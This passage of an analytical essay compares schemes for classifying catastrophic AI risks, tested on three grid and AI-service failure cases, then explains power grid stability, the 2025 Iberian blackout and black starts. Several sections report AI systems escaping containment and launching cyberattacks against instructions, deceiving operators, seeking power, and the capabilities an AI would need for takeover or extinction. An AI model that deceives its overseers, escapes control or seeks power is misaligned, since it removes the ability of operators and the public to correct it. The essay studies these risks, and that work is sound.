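Their example of diffuse responsibility is the "flash crash" of 2010. Share-trading programs from many companies reacted to one another and took more than $1 trillion off the value of the US stock market within minutes. People then reversed the damage. Critch and Russell doubt that people will always be able to do this. They compare a humanity that depends on AI to ants that feed on acacia trees and eventually lose the ability to digest anything else. The comparison suits case C, where the firms would have to rehire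 and retrain staff before they could work without AI, which would take far longer than reversing a fall in share prices.

### Accidents and uncontrolled AI

An AI that resists human control could count as an accident or as a separate kind of danger. Hendrycks and colleagues treat it as separate. They compare accidents, which they class as organisational risks, to the disasters at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, and they recommend audits, a stronger safety culture, several layers of defence and better information security. A rogue AI might pursue a flawed objective to an extreme, acquire new goals as its environment changes, or seek power as a means to its other goals. They see this as a more technical problem and want more research on how to control such systems.

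The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, divides risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include both everyday unreliability, such as invented facts and faulty code, and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or would require extreme sacrifices.

The report acknowledges that its categories overlap and do not cover everything. Loss of control, for example, can overlap with misuse. It requires an AI that can undermine human control, tends to do so, and works in a setting that gives it the opportunity. The report considers energy grids one of the critical settings. The tendency may come from flawed training, but a person could also instruct an AI to escape control, which would make the same disaster a case of misuse. The report's systemic risks category partly covers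 a gradual loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for important decisions.

In February 2026 the report judged that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control. That September its chair, Yoshua Bengio, told the UN Security Council that leading companies' AI agents had recently escaped containment and launched cyberattacks in violation of their instructions (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*).

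The report uses "systemic" for risks that result from the widespread use of AI across society and the economy, while the EU's AI Act applies the term to any risk of large-scale harm from general-purpose models. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) notes that the EU's code of practice for these models lists cyber offence as a systemic risk. A European regulator could therefore classify Case A as a systemic risk when a reader of the report would classify it as misuse.

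### The MIT AI Risk Repository

Such confusion is widespread. "Privacy", for example, can refer to a model leaking personal data or to freedom from government surveillance. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland maintain a database, the AI Risk Repository, to bring the many schemes together. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with 1,725 risks from 74 documents.

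The team searched Scopus, a database of academic literature, and seven preprint servers in April 2024. They also followed citations to and from the relevant papers and asked experts for suggestions, for a total of 17,288 records. Two people screened titles and abstracts, using software that learned from their choices to show them promising papers first. One of their conditions for stopping was a run of 50 records with nothing relevant. They screened 7,945 records and left the other 9,343 unread, then read 91 documents in full and kept 43. By December 2025, experts and other users had recommended another 122 documents, of which 31 qualified.

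Half of the 44 documents recommended up to March 2025 qualified, but only nine of the next 78 did. This may mean the collection is nearly complete, although schemes published after the original search are added only if someone recommends them. The team also excluded works about a single industry, so a classification covering only AI in power grids would not qualify.

The team copied each risk in its original wording where possible. Categories and their subcategories are counted separately, so "privacy risks" and "compromising privacy by leaking sensitive information" are two entries, and the total of 1,725 is larger than the number of different risks.

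To classify the entries, the team applied an existing scheme to a sample of risks, revised it where the risks did not fit, and repeated the process until the categories were stable. Their causal taxonomy, which they built from Yampolskiy's scheme, classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI caused it, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment. Each of these three factors also has an "other" category for mixed or unclear cases.

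The team found enough detail in the documents to classify 1,480 entries this way. They attributed 42% to AI systems and 38% to humans, and placed 62% after deployment and 13% before it. Intentional and unintentional causes were equally common, at 35% each. These figures measure how often writers mention a cause, which may differ greatly from how often that cause leads to harm.

A second classification, the domain taxonomy, sorts risks by the type of harm. The team developed it from a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Weidinger and colleagues. It has 24 subdomains in seven domains:

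- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
- human–computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harm
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

The domain taxonomy does not completely separate effects from causes, because "malicious actors" and the failure of an AI system are both causes. None of its 24 subdomains is specifically about electricity or other infrastructure. The average document covers eight subdomains, and only 7% of documents discuss risks from several AI systems interacting, such as cascading failures.

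Slattery and colleagues acknowledge several limits. One person coded each risk, and nobody has formally tested whether outsiders would choose the same categories. Companies now retrain and update models after release, which makes the stages of deployment harder to separate. The database also doesn't cover how likely or severe each risk is, or how the risks affect one another.

A related project uses a language model to apply both taxonomies to reported incidents. It also rates the severity of each incident. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* warns that these ratings miss harm that builds up across many events. The growing dependence in case C would probably not appear until the services failed.

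### The three cases in each scheme

The table places the three test cases in each scheme. Some of the placements are debatable, especially for case C.

| Scheme | Case A: attack on a grid | Case B: error by a grid operator's AI | Case C: shared AI services fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* | Deliberate act, after deployment | Mistake, after deployment | No clear place |
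| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Misuse | Accident | Structure |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Malicious use, or AI race if a state attacks | Organisational risk | AI race |
| Critch and Russell | Criminal or state weaponisation | Worse than expected | Diffusion of responsibility |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Misuse | Malfunction | Systemic risk |
| Slattery and colleagues, causal taxonomy | Human, intentional, after deployment | AI or other, unintentional, after deployment | Other, unintentional, after deployment |
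| Slattery and colleagues, domain taxonomy | Malicious actors and misuse | AI system safety, failures and limitations | Human–computer interaction |

The schemes are most alike in how they treat case A, but even there they can lead readers to focus on different people. Zwetsloot and Dafoe associate misuse with efforts to change an attacker's motives or access. Hendrycks and colleagues also want to hold the AI's developer legally liable. They discuss cyberwarfare under the AI race, so an attack by a state becomes partly a matter for diplomats.

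Critch and Russell ask about the AI's creators, who may not be its users. If the attackers in case A built their own system, the case counts as weaponisation. If they used a commercial model, its creators intended no harm, so the case belongs to one of the earlier types. Critch and Russell give the unexpected repurposing of a research prototype as an example of harm that is "bigger than expected". The developer then has to explain why it did not foresee the attack.

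If the software is the main problem, Case B is a malfunction and the supplier should make the software more reliable. But the staff also trusted the software too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this tendency automation bias and discusses it under systemic risks to human autonomy, while the domain taxonomy lists overreliance under human–computer interaction. The power company can do more than the supplier to reduce overreliance, for example by training its staff to question the system's advice.

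Case C does not fit well into several of the schemes. The report's two sections on systemic risks cover jobs and human autonomy, and neither deals with a sudden halt in essential services. The domain taxonomy's entry on overreliance is mostly about individual users. If one supplier's flaw brought down all the services, Critch and Russell's first question could lead to that supplier, and the case would be classified as "worse than expected". A regulator might then penalise the supplier and leave the other firms just as dependent on whoever replaced it. Only the firms acting together, or a government, could do much to reduce that dependence.

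The schemes also classify uncontrolled AI differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats an AI's deception of its operators to achieve its own goal as a malfunction. In the causal taxonomy the same behaviour would be intentional, because Slattery and colleagues apply that label to the expected results of an AI's goals as well as a person's. The word "malfunction" suggests that the developer should repair the system. If the AI is acting intentionally, its operators also need to guard against it as they would against a dishonest employee.

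Some recent schemes classify risks by both cause and target. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) has separate classes for misuse and criminal risks, information integrity risks, and critical system risks. A criminal attack on a power grid could belong to both the first and third classes.

People can also classify remedies separately from causes. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* describes a database of more than 2,200 measures from 47 frameworks, sorted by who should carry them out, at what stage and against which risk. A power company could search it for precautions against case B without first deciding who would be to blame.

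### Several causes at once

The main objection to all these schemes is that real accidents have several causes at once. Negligence is especially hard to place. A company that skips a safety test does not want a disaster, but it is not merely unlucky if one happens. A commenter on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x risk dichotomy* placed negligence between accident and misuse, and understood the post to mean that negligence might account for most of the existential risk from AI.

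Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the word "accident" can still imply blame when a risk comes from deploying a technology or product. People describe the crashes of the 737 MAX airliner as accidents and still blame Boeing. Shah agreed that in other situations the word suggests nobody is to blame, but said "structural" sounds much more like a claim that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Moving a risk from "accident" to "structure" may therefore draw attention to competition while making it easier for a careless company to avoid blame.

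Defenders of single categories reply that one main contributor usually stands out, as Turchin and Denkenberger hold. Yampolskiy accepts that most problems fit several of the eight pathways, but lists each under the one where it is most likely to occur. Choosing one category gives investigators a place to start and avoids a long list of contributing causes, which can leave everyone waiting for someone else to act.

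Turchin and Denkenberger cite the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018 as an example of both driver error and poor software. Drawing on later investigations, Zwetsloot and Dafoe report that the car detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

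Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. On this account, they were wrong about the main contributor, because better vision would have made little difference while the brake was off. Three other causes remain: the driver's inattention, the engineers' decision to turn off the brake, and the pressure on those engineers. Removing any one of these could have prevented the death, so the facts alone do not make one of them the main cause.

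People can still choose a main cause once they decide what they want to prevent. An engineer working on the next version of the car should start with the disabled brake. A regulator of the whole industry should pay more attention to the competitive pressure, since another team in the same position might take a different risk. The objection is right about explaining an accident, but the reply is reasonable advice on where to begin.

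The crash is also hard to place in the schemes. Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme could class it as an organisational risk or as a result of the AI race, which includes putting profit before safety. It was hardly a brake malfunction, because people had turned the brake off. In the causal taxonomy, a human caused it unintentionally, but it is unclear whether a test car on a public road counts as deployed. If the harm had been large enough for Critch and Russell's tree, the choice between "worse than expected" and wilful indifference would depend on how much risk the engineers expected.

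Chin avoids single categories by describing each risk along seven dimensions:

- whether the harm is intentional
- whether the AI succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful
- whether humans, AI or both cause the harm
- whether one agent or several are involved
- whether the causes form a simple chain or interact through feedback
- whether the harm reaches outsiders
- whether it is a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier one

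Chin then matches the answers to precautions. Companies can check their customers' identities to prevent intentional harm, and analyse the causes of past failures to prevent unintentional harm. Where causes interact, as in a supply chain that a small disruption can bring down, Chin recommends methods that examine the whole system. Case B would need both failure analysis and a study of how faults spread through the grid, whereas the single label "malfunction" suggests mainly failure analysis.

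Describing a risk along more dimensions captures more of its causes but still requires judgement. For example, Chin rates the reach of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as "internalised", meaning that the consequences fall mainly on those directly involved, although most victims of an engineered pandemic would have had no part in releasing it.

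## Classification by how the harm unfolds and what it breaks

Cases A and B have different causes, but either could leave the same region without power. Some researchers set causes aside and classify AI disasters by how the harm unfolds, which affects how much time there is to respond. Others classify them by which essential systems fail, as an emergency planner would.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

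Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe. A decisive risk is the possibility of one abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. An accumulative risk builds up through many smaller disruptions, which weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

The paperclip maximiser is the standard example of a decisive risk. The argument assumes that a system of any intelligence could have almost any goal, and that most goals would give a very capable AI a reason to protect itself and gather resources. According to Kasirzadeh, it also assumes that a single superintelligence causes the disruption, that society's infrastructure is connected densely enough for that system to reach all of it, and that nothing holds the system back, because each gain in computing power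 makes the next one easier.

The main objection is that defenders of this argument rarely describe the catastrophe in physical detail. Chin observes that they usually argue that disaster is the default result of building a superintelligence, without setting out the steps that lead to it. Defenders can reply that a chess novice playing a grandmaster can predict losing without knowing which moves will be played. That is a fair reason for not specifying tactics, but defenders are still assuming that the machine has the means to act.

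According to the accumulative argument, AI could cause a global catastrophe without superintelligence. Many ordinary AI systems would each do local harm, these harms would reinforce one another as they spread through connected institutions, and each one would leave society less able to cope with the next.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated media have made rational public debate almost impossible, and networks of hijacked household devices are used for increasingly sophisticated attacks on infrastructure. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down financial markets that were already unstable. Distrust and disinformation hinder attempts to restore order, and governments occupied with their own crises cannot coordinate a response.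 Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

This example is weaker than the argument it illustrates. Kasirzadeh claims that even a modest shock could topple a weakened society, but simultaneous blackouts on three continents would be a disaster for a healthy one too. To judge how much the earlier damage mattered, one would have to compare how the same attack would affect both.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. Kasirzadeh replies that earlier civilisations were far less connected than today's, citing the COVID-19 pandemic, which quickly disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. The pandemic shows that disruption can spread fast, but not that recovery has become impossible. Connections can also help countries recover, since one with food or spare parts can send them to one without. The accumulative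 argument is therefore more convincing about how a global catastrophe could begin than about why it would be permanent.

For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends that governments have central control of advanced AI, similar to the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, Kasirzadeh recommends that many bodies each monitor one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for weaknesses across the banking system.

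### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slow route to existential catastrophe that does not need a final shock. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures currently serve people's interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems in line deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also indirectly, because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
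3. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Problems in one system make the others worse, for example when companies use their wealth to shape the law.
6. If all the systems drift in this way, people permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and may be unable to keep themselves alive.

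Kulveit and colleagues report that consumer spending makes up about 70% of US economic output, and that labour's share of that output has stayed near 60% for over a century. The economy consists mostly of people making things for other people. They expect competition to end this arrangement, because a firm that keeps people in charge may lose business to firms that do not. If wages shrink and nothing replaces them, people lose most of their influence over what the economy produces. A government funded by taxes on AI profits also has less reason to listen to its citizens.

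In the milder outcome, people remain well off while more and more economic activity serves other purposes. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and the economy no longer maintains the infrastructure and supply chains that people need to survive. Power stations could run at full output throughout, supplying data centres while households could not afford electricity, so monitoring only for blackouts would miss this kind of loss.

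The main objection to both slow routes is that people would resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe only feedback that makes matters worse, so society moves towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people decide whether to walk through. That decision depends on what people believe about AI as well as on what it does, just as a rumour can cause a run on a sound bank.

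This criticism is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice the danger and coordinate to stop it. They think people might fail, because companies enriched by AI could use their money to influence politics and public opinion. But Jedlička is right that opposition deserves more attention than either account gives it. Workers can halt an economy only while it still needs them, so resistance may be most likely to work early, when the danger is hardest to see.

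Jedlička does not conclude that opposition would make the change safe. Opposition could turn into major social conflict, and the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause some of the most serious disruption.

### Which system fails, how it spreads and why prevention fails

Disasters that unfold at the same speed can disable different systems. *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) classifies disasters by the critical system that fails, the way the failure spreads around the world, and the reason people do not prevent or contain it. It covers disasters that could kill a significant portion of humanity, but sets no exact figure. For example, an asteroid impact could become a global catastrophe if nobody had the technology to deflect the asteroid, the atmosphere spread the dust worldwide, and the lack of sunlight ruined food production.

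A system is critical if a large enough disturbance to it could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. Avin and colleagues sort these systems into seven levels, from lowest to highest: physical conditions, chemical cycles, cells, organs, whole organisms, ecosystems and human technology. A person dies if the lower systems fail. The higher ones, such as food supply and health care, keep the population at its present size and help it withstand shocks. They warn that a severe and prolonged loss of water or electricity could disturb these higher systems and so do more harm than the original event.

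Electricity and food therefore have their own categories in this scheme, unlike in Yampolskiy's grid and most other schemes based on cause. In those schemes, an attack and a software error belong in different categories even if they shut down the same substations. Avin and colleagues would put both under electricity, along with any natural disaster that had the same effect.

This arrangement helps planners find measures that work against several dangers. Asteroid impacts, huge volcanic eruptions and nuclear wars could all block sunlight, so ways to produce food without it would help after any of them. Avin and colleagues also list digital resilience, which means protecting critical computer systems against error and malice. This would help in both case A and case B. They add that a measure useful against several risks does not automatically deserve priority, because its cost and effectiveness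 and the probability of each risk also matter.

Avin and colleagues treat spread as a separate dimension because a local failure, such as a bad harvest in one region, falls far short of a global catastrophe. They sort the mechanisms of spread into three groups: natural global processes, such as winds and ocean currents; networks that people have built, such as air travel and the internet; and things that copy themselves, such as viruses, computer worms and ideologies. These mechanisms can combine, as when a worm travels through digital networks and disrupts mines and power plants.

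No power grid covers the whole world, so a blackout in one region needs some other way to become global. Malware could attack similar equipment elsewhere, or factories in other countries could run short of parts that only the blacked-out region makes.

Prevention can fail through individuals, through relations between people, within institutions, or beyond any one institution. Before the Fukushima accident, Japan's nuclear regulators were also supposed to promote the industry, which Avin and colleagues count among the failures behind the disaster. They do not combine this dimension with the other two in a single table, because it would split every scenario into many finer ones. For example, a pandemic that spread because governments neglected to monitor animal diseases would need a separate entry from one that escaped from a laboratory. The published tables are therefore more useful for finding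 weak systems than weak institutions.

### Fault trees and pathway models

Preventing a disaster usually requires knowing the steps that lead to it, not just its category. Engineers often trace these steps with a fault tree, which starts from the unwanted result and works backwards to the failures that could produce it. They join branches with "or" where any one failure is enough, and with "and" where several must occur together. Engineers can also use the tree to calculate how likely a disaster is, but Critch and Russell's version does not allow this.

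In case B, a large blackout might require three failures: the AI makes a dangerous mistake, the staff do not catch it, and the automatic protection does not contain the fault. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI has a 10% chance of making a dangerous mistake each year, that staff miss one mistake in ten, and that the protection fails once in a hundred times. If these failures are independent, the chance of a large blackout is 0.01% a year, or once in 10,000 years on average. But the staff may rely on the same AI for information about the grid. If they then miss nearly every mistake, the risk is almost ten times as high, and the tree will badly underestimate it unless the analyst has noticed the connection.

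A pathway model works forwards instead, from a hazard through an event to its consequences. Chin applies this method to six catastrophic risks and also rates them along seven dimensions. Chin prefers the term "risk pathway" to "threat model" because the latter suggests an attacker. Like Koessler and Schuett, Chin sets the threshold for a catastrophe at several million deaths or severe worldwide disruption.

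For cyber offence, which covers case A, the pathway has four steps:

1. A company develops and releases a model with the ability to carry out cyberattacks. This ability is the hazard, although defenders can use it too.
2. A malicious person or group obtains the model.
3. The attack takes place. This is the event.
4. The attack damages critical infrastructure, disrupts supply chains or worsens international conflicts. These are the consequences.

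Precautions can target different steps. Developers can limit the model's abilities at the start, defenders can strengthen their networks, and emergency services can limit the damage after an attack. Chin assigns no probabilities to the steps, though other researchers have begun to quantify them for cyberattacks.

Chin's pathway for a gradual loss of control draws on work by Kulveit and colleagues. The hazard is AI with general abilities, the event is the replacement of human workers, and the consequence is that people lose their autonomy and may be unable to afford what they need to live. Developers can do little at the start of this pathway, because most customers want AI with general abilities. Most of the precautions therefore come later, and involve managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

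The division into hazard, event and consequence fits attacks better than slow harm. Chin also applies it to the environmental damage from data centres, but concedes that no single event triggers that damage. For geopolitical risk, where a race to develop AI leads to war, the event could be almost anything.

Chin rates cyber offence as "linear", meaning each step leads to the next without feedback or cascades. This is reasonable for the attackers' progress through a company's network, but much less so once they reach the grid, where one failure can overload neighbouring equipment. A full analysis of case A would need a pathway model of the attack and a grid model of the failures that follow.

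### Existential outcomes with and without a catastrophe

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) extends such pathways to three permanent outcomes: human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. These outcomes can overlap, but each needs its own evidence. For example, a society's failure to recover within 50 years does not prove that its collapse is permanent, because it may still recover later.

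These outcomes can come about in two ways. In the first, a dangerous process involving AI has serious real-world effects, the effects spread widely, and attempts to stop them fail. The result is a civilisation-scale catastrophe, which becomes existential only if people also fail to preserve or rebuild enough of what they had. In the second, people hand over important decisions to AI without any such catastrophe, gradually lose their influence, and eventually have no realistic way to regain it.

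Sienicki and Sienicki stress that evidence for one step does not establish the next. They apply this to critical infrastructure by separating two mechanisms that can look alike. Several services may fail at once because they share a weakness, or one may fail because another it depends on has failed. Simultaneous failures therefore do not prove a cascade. The remedies also differ, as using a variety of software helps against a shared weakness, while backup supplies help against dependence.

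They divide the total probability of an existential outcome between the two routes:

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E and not C)

Here C is a specified catastrophe to which AI contributes, E is any of the three permanent outcomes, and Q is the probability of avoiding all three if C occurs. The equation follows from the rules of probability and holds whether or not the causes are independent. Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate any of the terms.

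Suppose, for illustration, that P(C) is 10%, Q is 95%, and the chance of a permanent outcome without a catastrophe is 1%. The first route then contributes 10% × 5%, or 0.5%, so the total existential risk is 1.5%. Two-thirds of that risk comes from the route without a catastrophe, although a catastrophe is ten times as likely as that route.

Halving the chance of a catastrophe to 5% would reduce the first route's contribution to 0.25%. Raising Q to 97.5% through better preparation for recovery would achieve the same reduction, though only prevention would spare people the catastrophe. Prevention would also slightly increase the risk from the second route, because a world that avoids a catastrophe can still lose control gradually. If the chance of gradual loss of control in such a world stayed the same, the second route's contribution would rise from 1% to about 1.06%.

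The equation shows where two people disagree. One may think a catastrophe is unlikely, while the other thinks it is likely but that people would recover. Both could have the same low estimate of existential risk and still want to spend money on quite different things. For the loss of electricity and industry, the existential risk depends heavily on Q, and therefore on whether survivors could rebuild.

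### RAND's study of extinction

In 2025 RAND published a study of whether AI could kill every human. The team excluded lesser disasters, including the collapse of society, and did not try to estimate whether an AI would want to kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The three researchers began with the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. They tested this hypothesis on nuclear war, disease and climate change.

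The team concluded that even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors who could rebuild the population. It considered disease a more plausible route to extinction. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, but the team thought a combination of pathogens could probably kill close to 100% of people. The AI would then have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves.

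Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction either, because people could move to places that remained habitable, even the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. The team calculated that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic people produce every year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. An AI would have to get these gases produced without international monitors stopping it.

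According to Vermeer, none of these scenarios could happen by accident. An AI would have to aim to cause extinction, control the necessary physical systems, be able to persuade people to help while hiding its plans, and be able to keep operating after society began to collapse. A blackout would make the last requirement harder to meet, since the AI itself would need electricity and spare parts.

The study addressed a narrow question, so it has limited bearing on cases A, B and C, which all begin with harm far short of extinction. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reported that AI could still cause considerable devastation if people programmed it to do so and gave it access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

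*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the campaign group Existential Risk Observatory, objects that an AI could take control without killing nearly everyone, in the same way that Germany forced the Netherlands, a country of nine million, to surrender in 1940 after its bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI in control could then take as long as it liked to cause extinction. The group also asks why a system much more intelligent than the RAND researchers would limit itself to the three methods they examined.

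The first objection is correct that losing control takes far less than extinction. But the German occupation of the Netherlands ended after five years, so the example shows that a country can lose control quickly, not that the loss is permanent. The Dutch had allies abroad, though, and humanity as a whole would have none. The second objection is harder to answer because no list of methods can rule out an unknown one. It also makes the danger almost impossible to test, and, as conceded in the reply, the debate depends on which scenarios a person finds plausible.

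### Placing the three cases

The table places the three test cases in each scheme. It omits the RAND study because none of its three routes involves the loss of electricity or of shared computer services.

| Scheme | Case A: attack on a grid | Case B: error by a grid operator's AI | Case C: shared AI services fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh | Accumulative: a possible final shock | Accumulative: one of many smaller disruptions | Accumulative: weakened resilience, then a shock |
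| Kulveit and colleagues | Not covered | Handing decisions to AI, on a small scale | Growing dependence, but not the sudden halt |
| Avin and colleagues: what fails | Electricity | Electricity | Production, transport, banking and electricity |
| Avin and colleagues: how it spreads | Computer networks, perhaps through a worm | Connections between parts of the grid | Shared AI services and trade |
| Avin and colleagues: why prevention fails | Weak security at power companies | Staff who trust the system, and a company that lets them | No institution is responsible for the whole |
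| Chin | Cyber offence | None of the six risks | Gradual loss of control, in part |
| Sienicki and Sienicki | Through a catastrophe, if at all | Through a catastrophe, if at all | Either route |

None of the cases is decisive in Kasirzadeh's sense, because none involves a superintelligence. Case A is sudden for the people who lose electricity, but in this scheme it matters mainly as a shock whose effect depends on whether society can absorb it. The same attack could therefore cause a temporary emergency in one decade and start a collapse in another.

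Cases A and B involve the same critical system, so they require much the same emergency supplies. But they need to be handled separately during repairs, because attackers may strike again while engineers are restoring power.

Case B fits none of Chin's six risks. It is an accident, so it is not cyber offence, and the AI does not suddenly take over or gradually displace the workforce. Chin's seven dimensions can still describe the case.

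Case C could follow either route in Sienicki and Sienicki's analysis. If the AI services fail, as the case supposes, the halt in production could grow into a catastrophe. If they never fail, the firms remain dependent on them and have no pressing reason to retrain people in the old methods. That dependence would become an existential catastrophe only if it spread through most of society and people permanently lost the ability to change or replace the systems that served them.

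## What losing electricity and industry would mean

Cases A and B involve a blackout, and case C could cause one if the power companies' AI services failed. Most blackouts end within hours or days, because the equipment survives and neighbouring grids can help restart the one that failed. Industry would be lost for much longer only if something prevented that recovery, such as widespread damage to equipment or a failure so large that no working grid remained nearby.

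### How a grid stays in balance

A grid carries power from generating stations over high-voltage transmission lines to local networks, which deliver it to customers. Storing large amounts of electricity is still expensive, so the stations must generate most of it as people use it. FERC's *Reliability Primer* (2024), a guide from the US energy regulator, describes each large North American grid as essentially one machine. Its conventional generators spin in step, and the current alternates at the same frequency throughout, 60 cycles a second (50 in Europe).

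When customers draw more power than the stations supply, the generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls; it rises when they draw less. Heavy turbines resist changes in speed, and this inertia is the first defence because it gives a brief time to respond. Devices called governors then feed more steam or water to the turbines. If the frequency still falls too far, automatic switches cut off whole groups of customers to save the rest of the grid, which is called load shedding. According to FERC, the sudden loss of one large generator in Kentucky can lower the frequency from Miami to Toronto.

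Operators must also keep the voltage in each area within limits. Voltage depends largely on reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that sustains electric and magnetic fields in lines and machines. If an area has too little reactive power, the voltage drops and may collapse. Too much, which is common when lines are lightly loaded, raises the voltage and can break down insulation. Generators and special devices supply or absorb reactive power to correct the voltage.

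### How a fault spreads

Devices called relays monitor each power line and disconnect it if they detect a dangerous current or voltage. This protects the equipment, but the power the line was carrying immediately shifts to other lines. Suppose three identical lines, each able to carry 100 megawatts (MW), are carrying 80 MW each. If one fails, the other two have to carry 120 MW each, so their relays disconnect them as well, which is called a cascading failure.

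US operators must run the grid so that it would survive the loss of its most important generator or line. Under this rule, the three lines in the example could carry a total of no more than 200 MW. After a real failure, the operators have at most 30 minutes to prepare the grid to survive another. In many areas they guard against two or three simultaneous failures, but failures can still come faster than anyone can respond.

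In 1965 a badly set relay disconnected one of the lines carrying power from a station at Niagara. According to PJM's *System Restoration* (2022), a training course from an American grid operator, five more lines overloaded and disconnected within 2.5 seconds. Within four seconds the grid of the north-eastern United States had split into separate sections.

### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. The blackout was Europe's most severe in more than 20 years, and the first in Europe in which rising voltage drove the cascade of failures. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* put the number of people affected at more than 50 million. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. Their findings appear in the Power Magazine article and in ENTSO-E's briefing on the full report,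 *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026).

During the half hour before the blackout, power swung back and forth across the grid in two episodes. Operators stopped the swings by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, but this reduced the load on the lines and raised the voltage. They had also disconnected some shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, because the voltage had dipped during the swings.

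Just after 12:32, large solar and wind plants cut their output by about 500 MW. Spanish rules had these plants absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to the electricity they generated, whatever the voltage. They now absorbed less, so the voltage rose further, and some rooftop solar panels began to disconnect. The rest happened within half a minute:

- 12:32:57: a transformer near Granada disconnected, removing 355 MW of generation.
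- 12:33:16: another 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz.
- 12:33:17: wind and solar plants in several provinces began to disconnect, removing a further 928 MW.
- 12:33:19: Spain and Portugal started to fall out of step with the rest of Europe.
- 12:33:21: the alternating-current lines to France disconnected.
- 12:33:24: the last link to France shut down and the whole system collapsed.

Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which pushed up the voltage and caused more plants to disconnect. Load shedding worked as intended, but it was meant for a shortage of generation, and cutting off customers tends to raise the voltage further because it lightens the load on the lines. The panel's simulations showed that more inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised with their neighbours, but a larger reserve of equipment to control reactive power could have prevented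 the cascade.

The panel found several causes. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt lines to reach 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 elsewhere in Europe, and some plants had to stay connected only up to that same voltage. Other plants disconnected too early because their owners had set the protection wrongly. Several conventional power stations did less to control the voltage than the rules required. Staff had to switch the shunt reactors by hand, and only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32.

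The speed of the collapse matters for case B, where the staff might notice the AI's error too late. In Spain, 27 seconds passed between the first large disconnection and total collapse. People could do little once such a cascade had begun, so those supervising an AI that controls a grid would have to keep enough equipment in reserve beforehand.

### Restarting a dead grid

Most power stations need electricity to start, because they have to run pumps, fans and control systems before they can generate any. After a total blackout, a few stations must start without outside help, which engineers call a black start. Gracia, O'Connor and colleagues (2019), in *Hydropower Plants as Black Start Resources*, describe the process in a report for the US Department of Energy:

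1. A small source at the station, such as a diesel generator, powers the equipment needed to start the main turbine.
2. Operators use the station's output to energise a transmission line to a second station, which can then start too.
3. They reconnect customers gradually, keeping supply and demand in balance within each island of working grid.
4. They bring the islands into step and join them together.

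Reconnecting customers is delicate because an electric motor draws about ten times its normal power as it starts. Hydroelectric plants are well suited to a black start because they need little power of their own and their reservoirs already hold the water. They make up about 40% of the American units kept for this purpose, but only about 10% of total generating capacity. Gas turbines also start quickly, but they may depend on a pipeline that needs electricity to stay pressurised. Coal plants take many hours to restart, and nuclear plants usually take several days.

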